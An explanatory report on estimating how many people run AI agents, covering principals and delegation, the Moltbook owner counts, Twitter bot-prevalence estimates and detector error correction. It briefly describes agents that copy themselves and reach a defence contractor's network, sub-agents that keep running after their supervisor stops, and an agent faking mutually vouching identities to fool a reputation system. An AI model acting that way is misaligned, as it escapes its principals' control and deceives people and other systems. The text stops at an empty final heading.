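# Counting the People Behind AI Agents When One Person Can Run Many

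## What does it mean to count the people behind AI agents?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions over several steps, such as posting, buying or writing code. Software is easy to copy, so one person can run a single agent or a million, and the number of agents on a website is weak evidence of how many people run them. Platforms, researchers and regulators have to estimate the number of people from whatever traces the agents leave.

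Suppose a hundred AI agents have endorsed a blender online, each under its own name and in slightly different words. A shopper can't tell from the product page whether a hundred buyers each asked their own agent to post a review or one marketing manager set up all the agents. In the first case, the shopper has a hundred people's opinions, but in the second, the shopper has only the manager's biased opinion.

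Something close to this has already happened. Doublespeed, a startup backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used a farm of smartphones to manage at least hundreds of AI-generated social media accounts, according to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers*. A hacker had taken control of more than 1,000 of the phones. Wilkins writes in *Hacker Busts Startup Running Huge Web of AI-Generated “Influencers” on Instagram* that the hacker listed over 400 TikTok accounts, about half of which were promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were advertisements. One account, named Chloe Davis, had about 200 posts in which an AI-generated woman recommended a massage roller.

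### From the model to the principal

Several different things can answer to the word "reviewer" in the blender case, and a count of one is not a count of another.

| Term | Meaning | In the blender case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained language model itself | One commercial model may write all hundred reviews |
| Instance | One running copy, with its own context | A fresh copy may start for each review and stop afterwards |
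| Agent | A model together with its instructions, tools and permissions | A "busy parent" persona with access to the shop's review form |
| Account | The identity a platform records | The name and picture beside the review |
| Operator | Whoever sets up and runs the agent day to day | A marketing contractor |
| Principal | The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and who can direct or stop it | The blender's manufacturer |

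You can't reliably tell who controls an agent from the model it runs on. As *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out, two deployments of the same trained model are the same thing at the level of the model, and a single agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. Huge numbers of unrelated people use the same few commercial models, so a hundred reviews from one model are weak evidence of a single author. Reviews from several models are also weak evidence of separate authors, since one person can use several.

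The operator and the principal are different at Doublespeed, where the company runs the accounts and customers pay for the service. Counting operators gives one for the whole farm, while counting principals gives roughly one per customer, assuming that each customer decides what its accounts promote.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines the principal as the human or organisation to whom an agent's actions are "ultimately attributed". *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses the word more loosely, so the principal that gives an agent its task can be a user, a service or another agent. Anyone counting people therefore has to trace the chain of delegation back to a person or an organisation.

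Platforms usually hold only an owner record, which identifies who claimed an agent by something like an email address or a social media handle. The record is evidence of a principal but not proof, since one person can have several email addresses.

### Where the pairing breaks down

The simplest exception to one agent per person is one person running many agents. The title of Doerrfeld (2026), *One engineer, 50 agents*, gives the ratio for Amazon Web Services' Kiro team. Google's product documentation page *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a command that lets a user run a group of named agents, which split up a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board.

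Several people can also share one agent. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a move from one human working with one agent to whole teams sharing a workspace with agents. If eight colleagues give instructions to the same agent, it may have eight principals, or just one if the employer counts as the principal. Reid and colleagues list such multi-user agents and shared login credentials among the reasons investigators can identify an agent at fault and still fail to find an accountable principal.

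*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) observes that the law treats a corporation as a single actor even though its managers, employees and shareholders come and go. A firm with 3,000 staff can therefore be one principal, just as a single person can. This means a count of principals is not quite a count of human beings, and anyone who publishes one should state how it treats organisations.

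Agents can also start other agents. Arbel and colleagues imagine a person who taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which call on other companies' models, and months later the FBI comes to the door because something in the swarm used a defence contractor's network. Are the original and its copies one agent or eighteen? Arbel and colleagues think the answer should depend on whether the agents pursue the same goals, but concede that this is very hard to observe. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a paper on how agent populations grow, uses a simpler rule, counting an agent and the subagents it directs as one if the whole group works as a single system. The choice of rule matters less for a count of people than for a count of agents per person, because copying adds agents without adding anyone who directs them.

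Some agents may end up with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running unnoticed after their supervisor has shut down. Reid and colleagues would still attribute these sub-agents' actions to the organisation that first deployed them, though an organisation that has lost track of an agent can hardly direct it.

Control of an account can also change hands. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* reports that, in a later break-in at Doublespeed, an intruder tried to make the AI-generated accounts post memes calling Andreessen Horowitz the "antichrist". If the attempt had succeeded, any ownership record would still have named the old owner. These problems predate language models. In Burns's *How Many Social Media Users Are Real People?*, the disinformation researcher Ben Nimmo listed accounts that strangers had hijacked, accounts in one person's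 name that a team ran, and "cyborg" accounts whose posting was partly automated.

### Four separate questions

Suppose one person runs 91 of the hundred agents that reviewed the blender, and nine other people run one each. "Who is behind these reviews?" could then mean any of four things.

- How many principals are there? Ten. A statistical estimate might get near this figure from a sample, without anybody learning a single name.
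- How are the agents distributed among them? One principal has 91 and nine have one each. This takes evidence about the size of each principal's holding. The average, ten agents per principal, describes nobody in the example.
- Do two given agents share a principal? This takes something that ties the pair together or separates them, such as a common payment card or a common cryptographic key.
- Who is the principal? This takes a check on someone's identity and a link from that identity to the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls the combination identity binding.

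Each item on this list can be worked out from the items below it, but usually not from those above it. If every agent has a verified name attached, we can sort the agents by name and work out everything else. Knowing which pairs of agents share a principal is enough to group the agents, and the groups give the distribution and the total. Knowing only that there are ten principals leaves open whether each has ten agents or one has nearly all of them.

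An observer can also learn that two agents share a principal without learning who the principal is. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design for China's national identity system in which all of one person's agents carry a common reference. The body that registers the agents' keys can link them into a profile under a pseudonym. Sub-agents that share their parent's key are indistinguishable from it, so no one can tell which of them acted, but this does not affect a count of people because they all lead back to the same person. Reid and colleagues recommend a related measure, principal binding, which ties each agent to its principal so that other parties can tell when several agents have the same one.

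These four questions are often confused with a separate one, whether the principal told the agent to say something. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an outsider cannot settle this for a single post, because for any post an agent composed on its own, some private instruction would have produced the same text at the same time in the same place. A fast reaction to breaking news can suggest that no human had time to intervene, but a slow one proves nothing. This uncertainty doesn't affect counting, because a person who runs 91 agents is one principal whether they dictated every word or none.

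### False merges and false splits

Any method that groups agents by principal can make two kinds of error. A false merge treats two principals as one, which makes the count too low. For example, a method could easily merge two flatmates who each review the same blender over the same internet connection. A false split treats one principal as several, which makes the count too high. Someone who runs 91 agents and wants to hide that they all belong to one person will try to cause false splits.

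The two errors can cancel out in the total. If a platform splits the owner of the 91 agents into two people and merges two of the single reviewers into one, its total is still ten, but it has made two grouping errors. A correct total therefore doesn't show that a method can identify which agents belong together.

Whether a count is wrong also depends on what is being counted. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, the codes with which software identifies itself to a service. A service that counts keys will treat all the agents on one key as one principal. This is correct if the organisation is the principal, but it is a false merge if the aim is to tell departments or employees apart.

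### The effective number of principals

Ten is the correct number of principals in the blender case, but it is a misleading description of a page where one person wrote 91% of the reviews. The effective number of principals corrects for this. If p₁ is the first principal's share of the agents, p₂ the next one's share, and so on through all n of them, then

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

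For the blender, one share is 0.91 and the other nine are 0.01 each. The squares add up to 0.8281 + 9 × 0.0001 = 0.829, and one divided by 0.829 is about 1.2. The reviews come from ten principals but are about as concentrated as if 1.2 equal principals had written them. If each of the ten people had run ten agents, the squares would add up to 0.1 and the effective number would be ten. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

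The sum, 0.829, is the chance that two agents picked at random from the hundred, with the first put back before the second is picked, belong to the same principal.

Real account holdings can be lopsided in this way. Burns quotes the psychologist Shu-Sha Angie Guan on a survey of 378 users of the virtual world Second Life, who had 2.45 accounts each on average, with a standard deviation of 3.58. About 58% had only one. The effective number equals the number of people divided by one plus the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, which here gives roughly 121. The accounts were as concentrated as if 121 people had held equal numbers, even though these users ran their avatars by hand.

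Grouping errors affect the two measures differently. Mistakenly merging the nine single reviewers into one person cuts the plain count from ten to two but lowers the effective number only from 1.21 to 1.20. Mistakenly splitting the large owner into two people, with 46 and 45 agents, raises the plain count only from ten to eleven but doubles the effective number to 2.4. A platform that wants to know whether one party dominates should therefore be most concerned about mistakenly splitting its biggest owners.

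The shares can be of posts, purchases or votes instead of agents, and the result may be very different. If each of the nine single agents posted 91 times as often as each agent in the large group, all ten people would have equal shares of the posts, and the effective number by activity would be ten. The measure does not suit every purpose. In a ballot with one vote per person, the nine small owners are nine voters, so an effective number of 1.2 is not useful.

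### When many agents become a problem

Running many agents is often legitimate. Axios' *The bot population bomb* describes Gas Town, a system by the programmer Steve Yegge for coordinating dozens of coding agents, and quotes the investor Rohit Krishnan's guess that a world of eight billion humans will get to "a trillion agents very quickly". An engineer who uses fifty agents to write code misleads nobody, unless someone takes their output for the independent judgement of fifty engineers.

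Problems arise when people or software mistake agents for independent people. In a Sybil attack, which the computer scientist John Douceur analysed in 2002, one party presents several identities as if they were independent. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which an agent registers many identities that vouch for one another. The reputation system treats the number of endorsers as a sign of trust, so another agent checking it finds what appears to be a popular, well-reviewed business and goes ahead with the deal. If the system could trace all the endorsements to one principal, it could disregard them.

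*AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a University of British Columbia summary of an article in *Science*, calls the corresponding danger on social media "synthetic consensus", the illusion that everyone agrees. Platforms use a broader term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who is behind them. This behaviour does not require automation. If a company pays a hundred people to praise its blender, a perfect test for humanity would pass all of them, even though their reviews serve a single principal.

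AI agents can far outnumber the people behind them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only around 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

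## How many people were behind Moltbook's agents?

Moltbook is a site like Reddit, with threads sorted into communities by topic, but AI agents do the posting, commenting and voting while people watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. Meta announced on 10 March that it would buy the site, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

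Several outsiders have estimated how many people own these agents, and their answers differ widely. The security company Wiz arrived at one person for every 88 agents, while a team at the University of Passau arrived at almost exactly one person per agent. Both used the site's own records and neither seems to have miscounted, but their results differ because they were counting different things.

### How an owner claimed an agent

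Moltbook published an instruction file for agents on how to join. An agent first sent the site a name and a short description, and got back a key for posting, a web link and a code such as "reef-X4B2". The agent then passed the link to its owner, who claimed the agent by posting the code on X, formerly Twitter. Until the owner did this, the agent's status was "pending_claim". Afterwards, anyone could look up the agent's profile and see the owner's X handle, bio and follower count.

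Registering an agent therefore gave Moltbook no information about the person behind it, and in the first days the site didn't limit how many agents one person could register. Claiming an agent was harder because the owner needed an X account, and the file limited owners to "One bot per X account" to keep out spam. A later version of the file, reposted by the GitHub user gagan3221 in *moltbook*, has the same rule but also requires owners to confirm an email address before they post the code.

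Moltbook calls claimed agents "human-verified". Vishal Shah, a vice-president at Meta, wrote in an internal post that the Moltbook team had established "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. But the site tethers each agent to an X account, not to a person.

### The published counts

The best-known figure, 88 agents per owner, comes from Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. On 31 January and 1 February, Wiz's researchers saw records for 1.5 million registered agents and a separate table with just over 17,000 owners. They concluded from the ratio that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The press repeated the ratio as a fact about people. Fortune (2026) reported that "roughly 17,000 humans controlled the platform's agents".

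Most of the 1.5 million registered agents had never posted. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz collected posts from 100 Moltbook communities between 28 January and 2 February and found 24,144 different authors, or 1.6% of the registered agents.

For *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) collected all public posts up to 10 February. They came from 55,932 agents, and the owner details on the site linked to 18,651 different X accounts. About 30.9% of these accounts had no followers, which Li takes as a sign that someone opened them just for Moltbook. Another 6.7% had handles made of five letters and eight digits, which Li reads as a sign of automatic account creation. However, X also suggests handles ending in a string of digits to ordinary new users.

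Li also removed trailing numbers and common endings such as "bot" and "ai" from agents' names, then grouped any three or more agents whose remaining names matched. Of the first 22,020 agents to post, 6,823 (31.0%) fell into 1,448 such groups.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), by a Passau team, covered a longer period, from 27 January to 9 March, and found 106,916 X handles linked to agents. Only eight of the handles had more than one agent. The team concluded that there were "no bot farms" and that Moltbook consisted of 106,916 independent human-agent pairs.

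Moltbook publishes its own totals too. On 29 April its home page claimed 204,940 human-verified agents out of 2,888,068 registered.

| Who counted | Period or date (2026) | What they counted | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz | 31 January–1 February | Registered agents | 1.5 million |
| Wiz | 31 January–1 February | Owner records | About 17,000 |
| Tunguz | 28 January–2 February | Agents that had posted in 100 communities | 24,144 |
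| Li | 27 January–10 February | Agents that had posted | 55,932 |
| Li | 27 January–10 February | X accounts listed as owners | 18,651 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | X accounts linked to an agent | 106,916 |
| Moltbook's home page | 29 April | Registered agents | 2,888,068 |
| Moltbook's home page | 29 April | Claimed agents | 204,940 |

None of the sources in this table counted people. Even Wiz's owner records seem to have been mostly X accounts. Wiz found about 35,000 email addresses, but 29,631 of them were on a separate list of people who had signed up for a developer product. That leaves roughly 5,400 addresses for 17,000 owners, so Moltbook probably had only an X handle for most owners.

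### Is 88 agents per person right?

A large share of the 1.5 million agents came from one man, Gal Nagli, the head of threat exposure at Wiz. According to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*, Nagli posted on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts using a single agent. A few days later, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that he had directed his agent to register a million. Wiz pointed out in its own write-up that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, but did not mention that its researcher had done so.

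The site's growth fits what Nagli described. Li puts the number of registered agents at just over 150,000 three days after the launch, and eWeek gives 1.5 million for 1 February, a tenfold rise in about a day. Even a million accounts from Nagli would not explain the whole rise, so other people were probably registering agents in bulk too.

Leaving out Nagli's agents brings the average down a lot:

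- If he registered 500,000 of the 1.5 million, the other million agents divided by 17,000 owners gives about 59 each.
- If he registered a million of the 1.6 million agents that Huamani reports for 5 February, the remaining 600,000 give about 35 each. This compares agents on one date with owners from four days earlier.
- If all million were already on the site when Wiz looked, the remaining 500,000 give about 29 each. The AI Times' *Security Researcher Exposes Critical Moltbook Vulnerabilities* (2026), which is dated 31 January, already mentions roughly a million accounts, but it is an obscure outlet.

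Nagli's accounts also show that an average tells us little here. If he held a third of all registered agents, the effective number of principals was at most nine, however many people shared the rest. If he held two thirds, it was at most 2.25. So, measured by registrations, one security researcher using a script dominated a site that supposedly had 17,000 agent owners.

The 88 to 1 ratio has a bigger problem that removing Nagli doesn't fix. It divides all the agents by the owners of only some of them, because unclaimed agents almost certainly had no owner record. An agent that registered gave the site only a name and a description, so Moltbook had nothing to enter in an owner record until somebody claimed the agent. Wiz's account of the database is consistent with this, since each agent's entry held a token for claiming ownership and the owners were in a separate table.

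Wiz does not say how many agents were unclaimed. The AI Times describes Nagli's accounts as unverified and adds that most accounts on the site lacked verification through X. The outlet is a weak source, but its claim is consistent with Moltbook's later totals, which show that even in late April, owners had claimed only 7.1% of the registered agents.

If Moltbook enforced its rule of one agent per X account from the start, the 17,000 owner records would have belonged to about 17,000 claimed agents. The ratio of 88 to 1 would then mean that owners had claimed one in every 88 agents, and would not measure how many agents a typical owner had. The same division with the April totals gives 14 to 1. The ratio could have fallen that far without any owner giving up an agent, because it falls whenever a larger share of agents is claimed.

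Counting only the agents that posted gives a much lower ratio of agents to owners than Wiz's. Tunguz found 24,144 such agents, or about 1.4 for each of the 17,000 owners.

The unclaimed agents also had people behind them. Some may have belonged to people who tried Moltbook but never posted the code, and others to people copying Nagli's trick. The published data can't separate the two groups. So 17,000 is close to the number of X accounts that had claimed an agent by 1 February, but it isn't a firm upper limit on the number of people who had put one on Moltbook by then.

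### Is one agent per person right?

The Passau team's result has the opposite weakness. If Moltbook lets each X account claim only one agent, every X account in the data will have one agent, whoever is behind it. Someone who wants fifty agents will open fifty X accounts and appear in the data as fifty people, so every fleet becomes a set of false splits.

A figure of 99.99% looks much more like the result of a rule than of people's choices. About 42% of the Second Life users described earlier had more than one account, and an agent takes far less work to run than an avatar. It would be very surprising if only eight of 106,916 owners had wanted a second agent.

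Li disagrees about the rule, writing that the login system let one human account control hundreds of agents. Li gives no example of such an account, and the Passau data contain almost none, so Moltbook was probably enforcing the rule for most of the period up to March, though it may not have done so in the first week. Tunguz found 24,144 agents posting by 2 February, but Wiz had found only about 17,000 owners a day or so before. If only claimed agents could post and each owner could claim only one, there should have been at least as many owners as posters. Either unclaimed agents could post or some owners had several agents.

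By March the counts were much closer. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 108,490 agent profiles, slightly more than the 106,916 handles, and on 22 March Moltbook said it had 109,609 human-verified agents. The Passau team had apparently found nearly all the claimed agents and few of the others. This largely explains why its count was so far below Wiz's 1.5 million, which consisted mostly of unclaimed agents that the team did not collect.

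There is some reason to doubt that the 106,916 X accounts belonged to 106,916 different people. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 71.1% of them, or about 76,000, as "ghost" accounts, with no bio and X's default profile picture. At least half of all the accounts had no followers. Li had found that only about 31% of owner accounts had none in the period to 10 February, so the accounts that arrived later were much more likely to have no followers.

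The Passau team counted 24,478 new agents on Moltbook in the week before 8 February and 68,629 in the week after. In the middle of that second week, new posts reached 148,897 in a day while comments fell below 10,000. In the largest community, which held 63% of all posts, 64.1% of posts were automated messages for minting cryptocurrency tokens. Moltbook limited how often each agent could post, so anyone who wanted to mint more tokens had a good reason to run more agents, each of which required its own X account.

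This evidence is circumstantial, and an empty X account may still belong to a real person. Someone who doesn't use X has to open an account to claim an agent, and that account will have no bio, picture or followers. The picture data also look odd. According to the study, 98.8% of the accounts had the default picture, so about 28% had a bio but no picture of their own. People who write a bio usually add a picture too. The data may be missing most of the pictures, in which case a "ghost" is little more than an account without a bio.

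The study also reports that agents with ghost owners behaved much like the others. Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that an owner's identity has no bearing on what the agent does. But the two groups could also behave alike if many of the ghosts were ordinary owners, or if many of the accounts with bios also belonged to farms, so the result doesn't help to tell real owners from duplicates.

Li's matching names are more direct evidence that some people ran many agents. One group contained 167 agents called "coalition_node" and another contained 166 called "xmolt". It is unlikely that 167 strangers all picked "coalition_node". But the method also makes false merges. A third group contained 125 agents whose names the method reduced to "Gpt", and many people could have independently named an agent after a famous model.

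If each group of matching names had a single owner, the first 22,020 agents would have had 16,645 owners, about a quarter fewer. This test would miss an operator who gave each agent a different name. Li also found that four accounts whose names were not obviously similar had written 32% of the early comments, and argues that one person ran all four. Bot farms of some kind therefore seem likely, although the Passau team concluded otherwise from the handles.

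### A range for the number of people

The owner accounts give a rough range for two dates. For 10 February, the high figure is Li's 18,651 X accounts, which assumes that each belonged to a different person. Leaving out accounts that had no followers or had computer-generated handles gives a low figure of about 11,600. So the agents with known owners probably had roughly 12,000 to 19,000 people behind them.

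For 9 March the range is much wider, from about 30,900 to 106,916. The low figure excludes the 76,000 ghost accounts, which assumes that they all belonged to people who already had another account in the data. That assumption is too strict, since some of the ghosts were surely newcomers to X. But the low figure could still be too high, because someone running a farm can write bios or buy old accounts that already have them.

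| Date | Low figure | High figure | Claimed agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | About 11,600 | 18,651 | Unknown, as Li does not report how many agents each owner had |
| 9 March | About 30,900 | 106,916 | 1 to 3.5 |

Neither range includes people whose agents were never claimed, and a team that claimed an agent through one member's X account appears as one person.

For late April, Moltbook's count of human-verified agents gives only a doubtful upper limit on the number of people. The count rose from 109,609 on 22 March to 202,743 on 7 April, then by only about 2,200 over the next three weeks. Somebody could have claimed agents in bulk, or Moltbook could have changed how it counts, so it would be rash to assume that the jump represents 93,000 new people. The total of 2.9 million registered agents is even less useful, because one person with a script could have added a million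 of them in an afternoon.

The average owner in March therefore had between one and three and a half claimed agents, far fewer than 88. A few people could still have owned a huge number of agents each. If one person had opened half of the ghost accounts, they would have controlled more than a third of all the claimed agents on Moltbook, and the remaining owners could still have had one each.

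## Why does detecting bots not tell us how many people run them?

Nearly every account on Moltbook is supposed to belong to an agent, but on ordinary social networks people and programs post side by side, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to tell them apart. People often cite the resulting estimates of the percentage of accounts that are bots when they argue about how many "real people" use a site. These estimates are unreliable even as counts of automated accounts, and they don't measure how many people are behind the accounts.

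### How a bot detector works

A typical detector learns from accounts already labelled "bot" or "human". Researchers turn each account into a list of numbers called features, and an algorithm finds which combinations of features go with which label. The detector then gives each new account a score between 0 and 1, and the user picks a cut-off above which an account counts as a bot.

In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) used 1,150 features to detect bots. Some describe the profile, such as the account's age or the number of digits in its name. Others describe the gaps between tweets, the language and sentiment of the posts, or the network of accounts that retweet and mention one another. According to the review *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media*, such features can work because bots write fewer original tweets than people do, retweet more and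 leave shorter gaps between tweets.

The first examples were about 15,000 bots researchers had caught with decoy accounts (honeypots) and 16,000 human accounts. Given one bot and one human from this collection, the detector gave the bot the higher score 95% of the time. Varol and colleagues then had volunteers label 3,000 more recent accounts by eye. On these, the figure fell to 85% because the newer bots behaved more like people. The volunteers' labels were also uncertain, since any two volunteers agreed on only 75% of the accounts they had both labeled.

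### Why the estimates disagree

Varol and colleagues ran their detector on about 14 million English-language Twitter accounts that had each tweeted at least 90 times over three months starting in October 2015. They estimated that 9% were bots when they trained the detector on the honeypot accounts, and up to 15% when they trained it on the hand-labelled accounts. The well-known range of 9 to 15% therefore reflects the choice of training examples, rather than a margin of error in the usual sense.

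Twitter's own figure was much lower. The company told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users" (mDAU), which are roughly the accounts that log in on a given day through a website or app that can show ads. In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Twitter (2022) said that multiple human reviewers checked each of thousands of randomly chosen accounts every quarter. The reviewers could see private data such as contact details, and they counted an account as false or spam if it broke Twitter's rules on spam and manipulation. The count would therefore include a person who posted spam by hand but not a harmless bot that posted weather reports.

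This figure became the subject of a lawsuit after Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion in April 2022 and tried to back out in July. His lawyers alleged in *Defendants' Verified Counterclaims, Answer, and Affirmative Defenses* (2022) that a third of Twitter's "visible" accounts, those that publicly tweet, retweet or like, might be false or spam. Visible accounts made up about 30% of mDAU, so his lawyers argued that at least 10% of mDAU was false even if every silent account was genuine.

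Twitter (2022) replied in court that Musk's data included many accounts outside mDAU and left out most accounts inside it. It added that his team had used Botometer, the public version of the Indiana University detector, which had rated Musk himself as very likely to be a bot earlier that year.

Musk also complained, wrongly, that Twitter's sample of about 9,000 accounts a quarter was too small. If the reviewers judge correctly, a random sample of that size can estimate a share near 5% to within about half a percentage point. Mistakes by the reviewers are a much bigger worry. If they recognised only half of the false accounts they looked at, the true share would be twice what they measured, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

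Musk's own analysts gave him limited support. Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims of fake accounts* (2022) reports that two data scientists working for him had put fake accounts at 5.3% and 11% in early July. Duffy and Fung explain in *Elon Musk commissioned this bot analysis in his fight with Twitter* that the 11%, from the Israeli firm Cyabra, was a share of all Twitter users, so it can't be compared directly with a share of mDAU. Cyabra's chief executive conceded that the firm's algorithms would probably flag his grandmother, who jumps between topics, posts at odd hours and makes many grammatical mistakes. Another firm, CounterAction, put spam at between 10% and 14.2% of monetizable accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Musk Now Gets Chance to Defeat Twitter's Many Fake Accounts*. Musk gave in two weeks before the trial, so no court ruled on the number.

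Ng and Carley (2025), of Carnegie Mellon University, report a higher figure in *What is a Social Media Bot?* They ran a detector called BotHunter on about 200 million accounts that had tweeted about any of seven events between 2018 and 2021, including elections, the pandemic and the film *Black Panther*, and counted any account that scored above 0.7 as a bot. The average was 21.9%, with a peak of about 43%. The 21.9% appears to be an average over events, which would give *Black Panther* the same weight as the pandemic.

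Ng and Carley say their result is consistent with Musk's claim that about 20% of users were bots, but the match is probably a coincidence. Musk was talking about Twitter's users in general, whereas Ng and Carley studied accounts that had joined particular public discussions, several of them on political topics, which they say draw more bots. Their definition also covers any automated account, including a helpful one that posted coronavirus updates.

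| Source | What counts | Out of which accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varol and colleagues | Accounts that behave like bots | About 14 million active English-language accounts, 2015–16 | 9–15% |
| Twitter | False or spam accounts | mDAU, late 2021 | Under 5% |
| Musk Parties | False or spam accounts | mDAU, extrapolated from visible accounts, July 2022 | At least 10% |
| Cyabra | Spam and bot accounts | All users, 2022 | 11% |
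| Ng and Carley | Automated accounts of any kind | About 200 million accounts discussing seven events, 2018–21 | 21.9% on average |

All these figures could be correct at once. Accounts that post a lot are more likely to be automated than accounts that only read, so a sample of frequent posters should contain more bots than a sample of everyone who logged in. Counting posts instead of accounts changes the figure again. The Pew Research Center found that suspected bots had posted 66% of the tweeted links to popular websites, in a study surveyed in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022).

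### How a few mistakes distort a percentage

Suppose a detector flags 12% of the accounts on a site. Some of the flagged accounts belong to people, and some bots have escaped. To correct for this we need the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of bots it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of human accounts it leaves alone. The flagged accounts are the bots it caught plus the people it flagged by mistake:

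measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of bots and flags 120 of a site's 1,000 accounts. If its specificity is 95%, meaning it wrongly flags 5% of people, the true share of bots is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. The site then has about 93 bots, and the flagged accounts are 75 bots and 45 people. If its specificity is 90%, the true share is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 2.9%. The site then has about 29 bots, and the flagged accounts are 23 bots and 97 people. The person running the detector can't tell from the total which case is true. At 88% specificity, the detector would be expected to flag 120 accounts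 even if the site had no bots.

Specificity matters so much because people outnumber bots. A false positive rate that sounds small, applied to the 900 or so people in the example, produces as many flags as a sizable group of bots would.

The estimates in the table are very vulnerable to this problem. On their hand-labelled accounts, Varol and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 85%. If we put these into the formula with 15% of accounts flagged, the true share is zero. That is probably too low, because the researchers deliberately picked equal numbers of accounts from each part of the score range, and so included far more borderline cases than Twitter has. The real specificity was probably higher, but nobody knows by how much, and the estimate depends on it.

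Ng and Carley's 21.9% is also a raw share of flagged accounts. If BotHunter caught 80% of bots and wrongly flagged 10% of people, the corrected figure would be 17%, or about 3% if it wrongly flagged 20%.

### The critics and the developers

Independent tests of Botometer have found that it can miss many bots and flag many humans as bots. Ferrara's survey reprints a 2018 test in which an early version caught 97% of one set of fake followers but under 3% of a set called Bursty Bots. In a 2022 test on TwiBot-20, a well-known collection of labelled accounts, Botometer caught 30% of the bots and correctly identified 78% of the humans. At those rates, it would flag 22% of accounts on a site with no bots and 30% on a site with only bots, so the flagged share would change by at most eight percentage points however many of the accounts were bots.

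Some of Botometer's apparent mistakes could be errors in the labels it was tested against. *Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network* explains that crowdworkers labeled the TwiBot-20 accounts by looking for signs such as unoriginal or repetitive tweets, and that the dataset includes only accounts on which at least four out of five agreed. Dropping the doubtful accounts should make the test easier, but many people also write unoriginal or repetitive tweets, and the crowdworkers may have mistaken some of them for bots.

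The number of bots detected also depends on the cut-off score for calling an account a bot. In the same 2022 test, Botometer caught 80% of a set of purchased fake accounts at a cut-off of 0.5, but only 33% at 0.8. A higher cut-off wrongly flags fewer people but misses more bots.

Developers have both revised their detectors and defended them against critics. Varol and colleagues found that their system tended to flag very active users, organisations with several people posting, and people who tweet in more than one language. They added a classifier that ignores language to address the last problem. Ferrara, who worked on the 2017 study and was later due to testify for Musk, defends detectors as a valid scientific tool. He notes that accuracy was above 80% in most independent tests and that the developers designed later versions of Botometer to cope better with unfamiliar bots. This is a reasonable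 defence of using a detector to find suspicious accounts for a person to check. It does little to support estimates of how common bots are, because a detector can be 80% accurate even when most of the accounts it flags belong to humans.

Two of Botometer's developers, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, are more doubtful about counting bots. In Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022), they write that many accounts mix automated and human behaviour, so "mistakes are inevitable" wherever the line between bots and humans is drawn. They add that outsiders can't see the IP addresses and phone numbers that Twitter can. SecurityWeek reports that Menczer, whom Twitter had consulted, told the Associated Press that his guess was "not as bad as Musk said and not as good as Twitter claimed".

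### What language models have changed

Older detectors relied heavily on bots being crude. Ng and Carley found that bots used more hashtags and mentions than people did, while people replied more and posted more pictures and video. But their data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and a language model can write a relevant reply at almost no cost. In 2025, Ng and Carley still thought bots that use language models were uncommon, and cited a study that had found only one network of them. But a study would also find few of these bots if they were good at passing as human.

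*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and Wang, 2026) presents a detector for bots that use language models to adapt their wording and behaviour. Its introduction still gives the share of bots on Twitter as 9 to 15%, the range that Varol and colleagues got from accounts active a decade earlier. A correction for detection errors would be out of date in the same way, because a detector's sensitivity on old bots is a poor guide to how many new ones it misses.

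Benchmark scores can also overstate how well detectors work. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that random sampling causes this because the average human account is easy to tell from a bot. It recommends testing detectors on genuine users who post as often as bots do, and on elections later than the ones in the training data. It also warns that a detector that learns from its own output may learn from its false positives and end up suppressing "legitimate minority voices".

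Language models probably also reduce specificity. Many people now use them to draft or translate their own posts, so signs of machine-written text are weaker evidence that a program runs the account.

### Why a perfect detector would not be enough

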